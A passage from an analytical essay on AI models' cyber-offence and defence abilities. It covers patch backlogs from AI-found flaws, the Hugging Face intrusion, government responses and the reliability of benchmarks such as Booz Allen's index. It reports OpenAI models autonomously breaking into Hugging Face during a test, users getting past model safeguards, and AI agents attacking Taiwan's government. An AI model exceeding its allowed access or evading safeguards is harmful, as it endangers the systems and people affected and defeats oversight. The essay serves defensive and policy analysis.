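The trial was also an easy case because public code has already passed checks before publication, so departments could send it to an AI company with little extra review. The centre planned to include closed systems in a second phase, which will need more caution. In December, Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, reported a larger total from a programme called Project Dromos, which found more than 1,300 flaws in 18 departments. It found about 72 per department, compared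 with 45 per organisation in the earlier trial. These numbers depend on how much code the testers searched and what they counted as a flaw, so the increase does not show that departments had become less secure.

### Project Glasswing's backlog

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, has run into the same shortage of human attention on a much larger scale. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, but Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total.

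Anthropic keeps a separate and more detailed count for open-source software, which it searches itself. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Found by a Claude model | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any checks |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that outside security firms have examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real bugs, including duplicates and some that maintainers may choose not to fix |
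| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after an outside review, and 3,225 without one |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers have answered |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking findings for review first. The 3,225 unreviewed reports may contain false alarms, and maintainers have to check them themselves, although some asked for unreviewed reports.

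By May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on to a security mailing list. By November the share had risen to 12%. However, reports had grown by about 21 a day and patches by about three, so the backlog of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

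In May Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches. Most reports were recent, and maintainers were still within the usual 90 days. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss those patches. Open-source maintainers were also already so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The first explanation is now much weaker, because by November maintainers had had the original 1,596 reports for over five months. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from those reports, they would cover only 39% of them, though some of the rest were duplicates or false alarms that needed no patch.

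Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which is worse than Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting difficult flaws. They did not have to wait for volunteers, which probably mattered more than the choice of model.

Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic does publish cryptographic fingerprints of its findings (7,349 by November) and releases the details once the disclosure period ends, but readers can't tell from a fingerprint whether the flaw was serious or whether anyone fixed it.

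Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the published records about five months into the project. Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, could not explain the difference. Either number was under 2% of the 26,153 findings at that time, so the discrepancy does not change the main result. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the company's totals were lower in November than in October because it had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

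Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more worrying. Among published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% so. The sample may not be typical, but maintainers who can fix only a few flaws a week need to know which to fix first.

### Why faster discovery may change little

Removing a flaw from an organisation's machines takes five steps: discovery, confirmation, private disclosure to the maintainers, the release of a patch, and its installation. Let $d$, $c$, $r$, $p$ and $i$ be the number of flaws per week that people can get through each step. In the long run, the number of flaws that an organisation gets rid of each week can't exceed

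$$\min(d,c,r,p,i).$$

In this example, volunteers for the photo viewer discussed earlier can patch two flaws a week, and researchers find, confirm and report two a week. A hospital installs each patch five weeks after its release. Then an AI model raises the number of flaws found to 20 a week, but people can confirm and report only eight. The table shows the totals after ten weeks.

| Step | Without the model | With the model |
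|---|---|---|
| Discovered | 20 | 200 |
| Confirmed and disclosed to the volunteers | 20 | 80 |
| Patched | 20 | 20 |
| Installed at the hospital | 10 | 10 |

Flaws are being found ten times as fast, but the hospital has installed the same number of fixes. The volunteers now have 60 reports waiting, and a report that arrives in week ten will wait about 30 weeks if they handle reports in order. Reports from the fifth week onwards will still be waiting when the usual 90-day deadline passes. If the finders then publish the details, attackers will learn about flaws that nobody has fixed.

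The hospital would gain more from changes unrelated to the model's score. If it installed patches after one week instead of five, it would have 18 fixes instead of 10 in place after ten weeks. If the volunteers got enough help to patch four flaws a week, it would have 20, even with the five-week delay.

Faster discovery still has some value in this example, because the volunteers can use the 80 reports to fix the most dangerous flaws first if the severity ratings are good. A model can also draft patches, but people have to review them, since some patches in Team Atlanta's tests were faulty.

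Real delays are harder to measure. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but it gave this figure only six weeks after announcing the project. The average probably leaves out flaws that nobody had patched by then, which would make it too low. Neither Anthropic's update nor its later totals include data on patch installation. The usual practice is to wait about 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing details of the flaw, so that users have time to install the patch, but some will take much longer.

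### The Hugging Face investigation

A model with excellent scores doesn't help a defender who can't use it. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for the break-in, which happened during an internal test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The team first tried frontier models through their developers' services, but the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and used it to work out the order of events, which credentials the intruder had touched, and which activity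 was a decoy. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours instead of days.

CAISI had scored Claude Opus 4.8 well above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Building exploits is a different skill from analysing logs, so those scores don't show which model would have been better at the investigation. But a foreign ministry that chose between the two by score would have picked Claude Opus 4.8, which belongs to the model family that refused to help.

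Hugging Face credited the detection of the attack to its monitoring system, which uses language models that it did not name, and credited GLM-5.2 only with the investigation. Staff also had to close the hole, rebuild machines and replace credentials. Some accounts gave GLM-5.2 too much credit. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the company had used it to detect the attack as well as to understand it. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, an opinion piece by former China Central Television correspondent Wei (2026), credited the model in its headline with stopping the attack.

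Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told Forlini. Delangue's business depends on open models, but he had a good point that a company can't risk having its account flagged during an emergency. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials and attack records from reaching another company. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Hugging Face itself was more cautious, advising defenders to have a vetted model ready on their own hardware before an attack and writing that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

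OpenAI drew a different lesson and added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for approved defenders, and urged others to apply. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program, which removes certain safeguards for security professionals. If such schemes work well, they let defenders use the strongest models without giving attackers the same freedom. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack score rose steeply after OpenAI verified the account that Kassianik and colleagues used, so verification may make a large difference.

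But both companies' schemes existed before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had announced its programme in May, and *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) had described OpenAI's to Congress in June. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its scheme only after the breach. A defender therefore has to join a scheme in advance and check that the model will accept attack data, because an application made during an incident may come too late.

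Verified access also remains under someone else's control. Forlini reported that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards. A foreign hospital that had built its defences around either model could have lost access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once the hospital has downloaded it, but the hospital needs suitable hardware and people who can run it. A large ministry could reasonably arrange both kinds of access. A small hospital may have to rely on a security company that has done so.

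### Measures a government could publish

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that models' ability to find flaws helps defenders who also have trusted access, quick ways to set priorities and an effective repair process. It found that the strongest results for AI-assisted monitoring and repair still came from pilots and controlled settings. The report builds on NIST's six functions for managing cyber risk: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A government could publish at least one measure of readiness for each.

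| Function | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Govern | Share of essential services with a named person who can take them offline at any hour |
| Identify | Share of machines found in surprise scans that were already on the organisation's inventory |
| Protect | Days from a patch's release to its installation, and the share of machines still without it after 90 days |
| Detect | Hours before staff notice a simulated intruder |
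| Respond | Hours from the first alert to cutting off the affected machines, and the share of teams that have tested an AI model on real attack data |
| Recover | Hours needed to restore a service from backups in a drill |

For several of these measures, the slowest organisations matter more than the average. If most departments install a patch within five days but a tenth take 200, the median looks excellent while an attacker still has plenty of targets. A government should therefore publish the slow end of the range as well as the median.

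The government could publish a national total some months late without giving intruders much help, because the total would not reveal which department is slow. It should keep the results of individual drills private.

Departments could manipulate these numbers too. If a government counts only critical flaws, a department can improve its reported repair time by rating difficult ones as minor. The disagreement between Claude and the maintainers shows how much such ratings can differ. An outside auditor could re-rate a random sample of flaws and check that the affected machines have the patch.

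None of these measures would show how much of an improvement came from AI. For that, Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, recommended "uplift studies", which measure how a model changes the performance of the people using it. In its next trial, the British government could give half the teams a model and have the other half use ordinary tools on similar code. After three months, it could compare how many serious flaws each half had written and installed fixes for, and how many staff hours that took.

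## How governments read each other's scores

Until governments publish such measures, officials who want to judge a rival must rely mostly on model scores and press coverage. When officials give a result as a reason for a policy, that is better evidence that it mattered than if they only mention it, though they sometimes choose a policy first and find the reasons later. A policy that changed because of a result would be the strongest evidence, but other events in the same weeks could usually have caused the change. Kendall and Jarvis, for example, cited UK AISI's finding about Mythos in support of advice that would have been sensible without it.

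### Chen Yixin's article

On September 13, 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a signed article in the journal of the country's internet regulator. He named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI was making it much easier to find vulnerabilities and develop malware, according to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chen wrote of "serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure" but did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

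Neither Stan nor Martin reports that Chen quoted a test score, so Chen's article shows only that a senior official had noticed the models. Chen may have chosen which models to name more for their publicity than for their rank. OpenAI had offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders since May (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). The model had come only eighth in an American ranking published 11 days before Chen's article, although Chen may have finished writing by then.

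The first of the six risks in Chen's article was political, that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. Chen also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good". Dangerous American models that Chinese organisations cannot use support that argument. The article is therefore better evidence of how the ministry wanted readers to see American AI than of what its analysts believed.

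A day later the internet regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework, which treats loss of control as a core risk. This was probably not a response to Mythos, since such documents take more than a day to write and the regulator launched this one at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week. The framework is non-binding guidance.

Chinese companies and universities had reacted earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes Rock Shield, a project to make Chinese software platforms work together, and an alliance to train security specialists. The alliance includes eight universities and companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and QiAnXin, and has opened a cyber range for live exercises.

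Industry leaders justified the effort by citing Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos, so their complaint, like that of Zhou Hongyi of 360, was more about access than about any score. The article is unsigned and cites no government order. Anthropic had announced the model only 12 weeks earlier, and an alliance of eight universities probably took longer than that to arrange, so Mythos may have sped up existing plans or helped to advertise them.

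Chinese industry saw commercial potential in Mythos from the start. Ten days after the announcement, China Electronics News (2026) called it both a pressure and an opportunity, and predicted that leading companies with their own security models would benefit. Within weeks, the Chinese security company NSFOCUS had used a British government score as supporting material, reproducing UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in its *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026).

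### The American order of June 2

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called a "marked change" from a largely hands-off approach. The order lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to their models and expressly rules out a licensing system. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), it has the National Security Agency administer classified benchmarks. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) also lists measures for defenders, including a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and wider access to defensive AI tools for state and local authorities.

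The executive order officially cited the models' abilities as a reason for acting, stating that they "introduce new national security considerations" (quoted in DLA Piper's *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order*, 2026). The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) attributed the risk to models' ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits with little human help. Legal commentary on Mondaq linked the order to concern about Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

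This order is the best candidate for a policy that changed because of what a model could do. But both models were American, so the order was not a reaction to a rival's score. Public scores may not have been the main cause either. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic was privately warning senior officials in March that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, before UK AISI had published any results for the model.

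Concern about competition may have delayed the order. Trump called off a signing in May, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* mentions concerns that the earlier version could make American AI less competitive. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that technology executives had pushed back and that the final order was narrower. However, Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the signed text nearly identical to a draft leaked on May 22. Both accounts can be right if there were several drafts. It is unclear how much the objections changed the text.

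By August the White House was going ahead with the testing framework, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the standards were still classified, so foreign governments can't see which test results the US government considers dangerous.

Two other American decisions suggest that governments don't simply race to use whichever model scores highest. In June, the United States used export controls to block Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was about to stop using Anthropic's models for classified work. Booz Allen had ranked an Anthropic model first in the world for cyberattacks nine days earlier.

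### What commentators made of Chinese gains

American commentators drew conflicting conclusions from China's progress. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open-weight models had become so useful for attacks that restricting Mythos no longer made much difference. "Moot" is too strong, because GLM-5.3 took about four months to match Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The restriction therefore gave selected defenders some time to repair their software, though it could never have given them much more.

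IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* instead treats the same American model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Estimates of who was behind, and by how much, could also be badly wrong. In April, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic. GPT-5.5 closed that gap within weeks. If Americans could misjudge the gap between two American companies by that much, a ministry in Beijing could easily make a similar mistake.

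In *Red Lines*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) argued that officials should pay less attention to the gap between American and Chinese models and more to what Chinese models can already do. Remler argued that rankings make policymakers complacent when America's lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous to a hospital whether or not a better one exists elsewhere. This is a sound objection to the headline figure of "four months behind", but relative ability still matters to a defender who wants to find flaws before an attacker does.

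There is little evidence that scores changed policy on chip exports. Remler listed access to banned chips among the ways China seeks an advantage. But the AI Action Plan had called for stricter enforcement of export controls in July 2025, nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the 2026 scores could at most have strengthened an existing case.

Remler also wanted the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. A fast assessment would shorten the time that a company's own claims go unchallenged, but would leave testers little time to catch mistakes. Japan AISI's corrected run of GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours by itself. Under that deadline, testers might have had only the faulty score of 0.61 to publish.

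### Governments without access

Governments other than Britain's had a more practical difficulty because a private American company decided who could use Mythos Preview. The Council on Foreign Relations named eight members of Project Glasswing, all of them American companies. A German or Japanese ministry that wanted to try the model on its own code had to ask Anthropic, and the June export controls showed that the US government could also refuse. Japan AISI used Claude Opus 4.8 as the American model in its comparison with the GLM models.

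A request for access is better evidence of a government's beliefs than a speech, because the government has to approach the company and risk a refusal. But it doesn't prove that a score persuaded anyone. A government might ask because it wants to repair its software, because it wants to test claims it doubts, or because its neighbours have asked.

### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

On September 2, 2026, the American consulting firm and defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton released *The Offensive Frontier*. The report introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranked nine American and nine Chinese models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

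Half of each score is for finding vulnerabilities in compiled software without seeing the source code. One program was small and had a planted flaw, while the other was a large library with a real flaw. The other half is for how far a model gets through an intrusion into a test network, with and without a stolen login. Booz Allen scored what the network's logs showed, not what the models claimed to have done. The index is the average of the two halves. These are nine of the 18 results:

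| Rank | Model | Country | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | US | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | US | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| 5 | Kimi K3 | China | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | China | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| 8 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | US | 23 | 45 | 34 |
| 10 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 13 | 34 | 23 |
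| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | US | 0 | 27 | 13 |

Booz Allen wrote that its tests showed "no substantial differentiation between U.S. and Chinese models", but the nine American models average 38 on its index and the nine Chinese models average 19. Some of the gap comes from the choice of models. The Chinese group included older models such as GLM-4.5-Air, and its two best models were level with Opus 4.8. A politician could quote the same report as proof that China has caught up or that American models are twice as good.

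Booz Allen ran the models without extra tools to measure what they could do on their own. It then argued that risk should be measured for the whole system, including the harness, rather than for the model alone. Its main evidence was that Claude Sonnet, 15th in the ranking, "rivaled" Mythos when given an attack harness. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a gap of 67 points, but Booz Allen gave no score for Sonnet with the harness.

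Booz Allen did not test Chinese models with a harness built to get the most out of them, so its index ranks models on their own. The company's own argument implies that a foreign ministry should give that ranking little weight. Tencent's results on CyberGym support the argument, since a specialised system made up for most of an older model's weaknesses.

The results are also hard to check. Booz Allen repeated its tests but did not say how many times, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) complained that Booz Allen had left out the cost of the attacks and assumed that nobody was defending the network. Booz Allen called the network "defended" and had intrusion sensors in it, but did not say whether anyone acted on the alerts. The Next Web also noticed that Booz Allen gave nine leading models zero on the real flaw and then, in the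 same paragraph, credited Anthropic's models with finding it.

The rankings in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) were out of date within a week. Booz Allen reran the tests with newer models in an addendum, and the report now carries a notice that the new results replace the original rankings where noted. According to Sanabria, GPT-6 Astra joined Mythos as a model that could reliably take over the network.

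By October 28 the index covered 30 models, and Claude Opus 5 was first. Booz Allen (2026) reported that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had entered in seventh place and raised the best Chinese intrusion score from 47 to 70, compared with an American best of 86. The gap in intrusion, which makes up half of the index, had shrunk from 39 points to 16 in eight weeks.

The eight-week rise in China's score overstates how much its models improved in that time. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 before the first ranking came out, so some of the rise reflects when Booz Allen tested which model. The scores may also have reached a practical ceiling. Claude Opus 5 took full control of the network in every attempt, yet the best American score was still 86, the same as in September. If 86 is the ceiling, American models could keep improving while the index showed only China catching up.

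Booz Allen predicted in September that most models would match Mythos within six months, presumably meaning their successors or models with better harnesses. *Companies Have 6 Months to Prepare for Automated Attacks*, from the American site OODA Loop, presents the period as a deadline for defenders. *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), from the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, presents the prediction as a sign that Mythos's lead may be temporary, which is reassuring for a country whose defenders cannot use Mythos.

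Booz Allen has several interests in how people read the index. It launched the index alongside Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting AI attackers, and stated that such methods cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests (Booz Allen, 2026). In May, it had recommended banning the Chinese models it tested and making American ones the global default (Booz Allen, 2026). Lyons-Burt (2026), in *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*, reported that the company also became a partner of OpenAI in June. Booz Allen nevertheless ranked an Anthropic model far above OpenAI's, which is some evidence that it didn't adjust the scores to suit its partner. Its commercial interest is clearer in the advice that came with the scores, because alarmed agencies are likely to buy more cyber defence whichever model comes first.

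### Do scores speed up an arms race?

According to one argument, scores speed up an arms race because a government that sees a rival's high score assumes the worst about what the rival can do and deploys its own systems sooner than it otherwise would. The rival then sees the new systems and does the same.

The second step can be rational even when the score is doubtful. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival really has the ability, $L$ the loss if it does and the government is unprepared, and $C$ the cost of preparing faster. If preparing faster would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when

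$$pL>C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

If a government would lose 20 times as much by being unprepared as it would spend on preparing, a 5% chance of needing the preparations is enough to justify them. Outside testers could therefore lower its estimate of that chance from 50% to 10% without changing its decision to prepare.

Whether this leads to a race depends on what the government does faster. Installing patches sooner has few drawbacks and threatens nobody. Deploying an AI system that attacks other countries' networks is riskier, because it can go wrong and the rival may respond in kind. A government that leaves the rival's response out of $C$ will deploy such a system too readily.

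There is good evidence that officials notice each other's models, but less evidence that they study the scores. Chen's article is also some evidence of worst-case reading, since Chen inferred a serious risk to China's infrastructure from what the models can do, without giving any example of an attack. But official test results can also reassure people. In July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the newest American models, which gave Washington a reason to feel safer. Misreadings have gone both ways, and the six-month estimate for OpenAI is an example.

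The evidence is weakest for faster deployment. Booz Allen went through all three steps, from a ranking to a six-month forecast to a call to "aggressively develop" AI for authorised attacks, but it is a contractor, and its argument doesn't show that a government acted on it. *Is Cyber missing the Marque?* (Baccio, 2026) describes a White House memorandum, issued in August, on private companies' part in government-authorised attacks. The memorandum came out about two weeks before the index, so the index can't have caused it.

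Some measures also slowed access to models. In the United States, the June order encouraged testing before release, and the export controls kept two of Anthropic's models from users. A government that cared only about speed would have taken neither measure. In China, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

### Real attacks, sales and old rivalries

Officials also had to worry about real attacks. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a July intrusion in which up to eight AI agents attacked Taiwan's government for four days. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company Dream, which reported the attack, could not determine which model the attackers had used. In August the Taiwanese company TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after giving some of the work to DeepSeek and other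 open-source models.

TeamT5's chief analyst described DeepSeek as "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". The two DeepSeek models in Booz Allen's first ranking came 10th and 11th. If those groups used similar versions, they chose weak restrictions, and perhaps a low price, over a higher score.

These cases could explain alarm in Taipei or Washington even without any benchmark. They explain Chen's article less well, since Chen gave no example of an American model attacking China. They also don't support the most dramatic forecasts. Martin said in September that vulnerability reports had reached record levels but attacks had not risen in proportion. In November, *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026) found that smaller criminal groups were trying AI attack tools but most leading ransomware gangs were not.

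Companies have their own reasons to promote either alarm or speed. Security companies in both countries sell protection against the models they describe as weapons, and American technology executives objected to an order that asked for early access to their products. These companies also supply many of the scores and forecasts, so the effect of a score is hard to separate from that of the sales campaign around it.

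The rivalry is also much older than the scores. Taiwan counted an average of 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against its government networks in 2024. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized websites belonging to a hacking group that had worked since 2018 for a contractor whose clients included Chen's ministry. Lee noted that the group had built its scanning system with human engineers, years before people considered giving such work to AI agents. China and its targets would have reason to strengthen their cyber forces even if nobody had published a benchmark.

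Scores may still affect when governments make decisions, or help one side win an argument inside a government. Historians could test this with internal records. If officials approved a system soon after a rival's high score and reconsidered when outside testers lowered that score, that would be good evidence that the score mattered. If they went ahead anyway, they probably only used the score as a convenient argument.

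## What the cases show about checking a claim across borders

Internal records may one day show whether a score changed a decision. Until then, a government that reads a rival's score has to judge whether to believe it, and that judgement depends largely on who else can repeat the test.

Two other results from 2026 are useful for comparison. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, presents a set of simulated attacks on which an American model ranked first. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they kept their methods secret.

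| Claim | Who ran the test | Who could rerun it | Public tasks? | Attempts | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams patched 43 of 63 flaws in DARPA's final | The organisers | Researchers with the organisers' records | Not before the final | One run per team | DARPA and the winners |
| Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones | UK AISI | Nobody without Anthropic's permission and UK AISI's range | No | 10 | Anthropic and UK AISI |
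| GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy | UK AISI | Nobody without OpenAI's permission and UK AISI's range | No | 12 | OpenAI and UK AISI |
| Kimi K3 is well behind American models | UK AISI and CAISI | Anyone, but only for Kimi K3's public tasks | Some | 10 on the range | American developers |
| Tulongfeng matches Mythos | 360 | Nobody outside 360 | No fixed tasks | Not disclosed | 360 |
| GLM-5.3 scores 84.5% on CyberGym | Z.ai | Anyone with the hardware | Yes | 1 | Z.ai |
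| TieYing scores 96.35% on CyberGym | China Mobile | Nobody outside China Mobile | Yes | Not reported | China Mobile |
| GLM-5.3 scores 8.34 out of 16 on ExploitBench | Japan AISI | Anyone with the hardware | Yes | 1 per flaw | Z.ai |
| GPT-5.5 leads on AgentCyberRange | Fudan University | Anyone with access to the models | Yes | 3 | OpenAI |
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI | At most, the governments they briefed | No | Not disclosed | Both companies |

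The most alarming results are the hardest for outsiders to check, because companies and testers hold back whatever they consider dangerous. Observers abroad therefore can't easily tell a dangerous result from an empty claim. Anthropic's claims about Mythos were more believable than 360's claims about Tulongfeng, mainly because Anthropic had let UK AISI test its model.

### Rerunning an open-weight model

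Open weights give a foreign tester the most freedom. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after Z.ai released the model. Testers can also change their settings and try again, as Japan AISI did with GLM-5.3. They can compare cryptographic fingerprints of their copies to confirm they have the same model.

A rerun proves that a particular set of weights reached a particular score in a particular harness. It can't show whether the developer has a stronger unreleased model or whether the score reflects memorisation.

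Some tests of open-weight models take place before the weights are available. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results for Kimi K3 on July 23. Moonshot AI planned to release the weights by July 27, so the testers had to use a hosted copy. A company could serve testers a better or worse model than the one it later publishes. There is no sign that Moonshot did this, and anyone could check by repeating the public tests on the downloaded weights.

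Outsiders can test an open model's safeguards in the same way. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai can repeat the GLM-5.3 test, but to repeat the Claude test it would need an account that Anthropic could close.

### Testing a closed model by agreement

The British and American institutes have tested closed models by agreement since 2024, when they tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release, according to UK AISI. Such a test can cover an unreleased version with its filters off, as UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra did, but the results apply only to the version tested. Readers in other countries also have to trust the institute's account of what the developer supplied.

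Chinese engineers can rerun a foreign test of GLM-5.3 but not one of Mythos, because testing Mythos requires Anthropic's agreement. Even if Anthropic sold ordinary access in China, its filters could block many of the tasks, so the engineers would not be testing what UK AISI and CAISI tested. An error in the Chinese model's score is therefore much easier to discover than an error in the American model's, although the published gap depends equally on both scores.

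The asymmetry comes from how companies release their models. Americans can't test Tulongfeng or TieYing, and a Brazilian ministry has no more right to test Mythos than a Chinese ministry does. But China's best-known models are mostly open and America's strongest are closed, so Washington can learn much more about its rival's published models than Beijing can. Beijing could then overestimate American models and prepare for attacks they can't carry out, or dismiss accurate warnings as advertising.

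Chinese researchers can still test American models that are on general sale, as the Fudan researchers did.

### A Chinese test that an American model won

AgentCyberRange has two parts. One contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, and the other has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. In some of the networks, another AI agent acts as a defender and reacts to suspicious activity. UK AISI's ranges had no such defender. Software checks the target for evidence of a break-in, so a model's claim of one isn't enough to earn credit.

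Liu and colleagues gave each of six models three runs, with a two-hour limit and a fixed number of steps. These are the average results when the models received no hints:

| Model | Country | Web flaws exploited | Network tasks completed | Average time on networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | US | 16.1% | 31.7% | 85 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | US | 14.6% | 15.0% | 92 minutes |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | China | 12.4% | 13.0% | 90 minutes |
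| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 8.2% | 12.2% | 81 minutes |
| GLM-5.1 | China | 8.2% | 11.4% | 111 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 3.0% | 5.7% | 104 minutes |

GPT-5.5 had a large lead only on the networks. On the web applications, it made 53 successful finds over three runs and Opus 4.7 made 48, so they did about equally well. On the networks, Opus 4.7 was barely ahead of Qwen 3.7 Max, so the test shows a large lead for one American model but not for American models in general.

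Results also varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.5 exploited 31 different web flaws, but only 17 of them in more than one run. Its total of 53 successful exploits across three runs implies that it exploited only five of the flaws in all three.

The time limit may have lowered some Chinese models' scores. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes on the networks, so many of its runs must have come close to two hours. It could have lost points because of slow hosting rather than a lack of skill. The limit explains less of the low score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which averaged 81 minutes.

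Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 network runs, and the researchers left these out of its score. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure skill, but it removes a lot of evidence from a test with eight networks and three runs of each.

Liu and colleagues released the tasks and the harness, so OpenAI, Z.ai or a third country's institute can rerun the test. That is a better reason to believe the result than the fact that a Chinese university ranked an American model first. The ranking is more believable than a Chinese win would have been, because it brings the university no national prestige, but there are other possible motives for reporting it. Researchers want other people to use their benchmark, and a ranking that looked patriotic would put them off. A finding that American models can break into company networks also fits the warning that China's minister of state security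 published in September.

### Leaderboard entries and confirmed flaws

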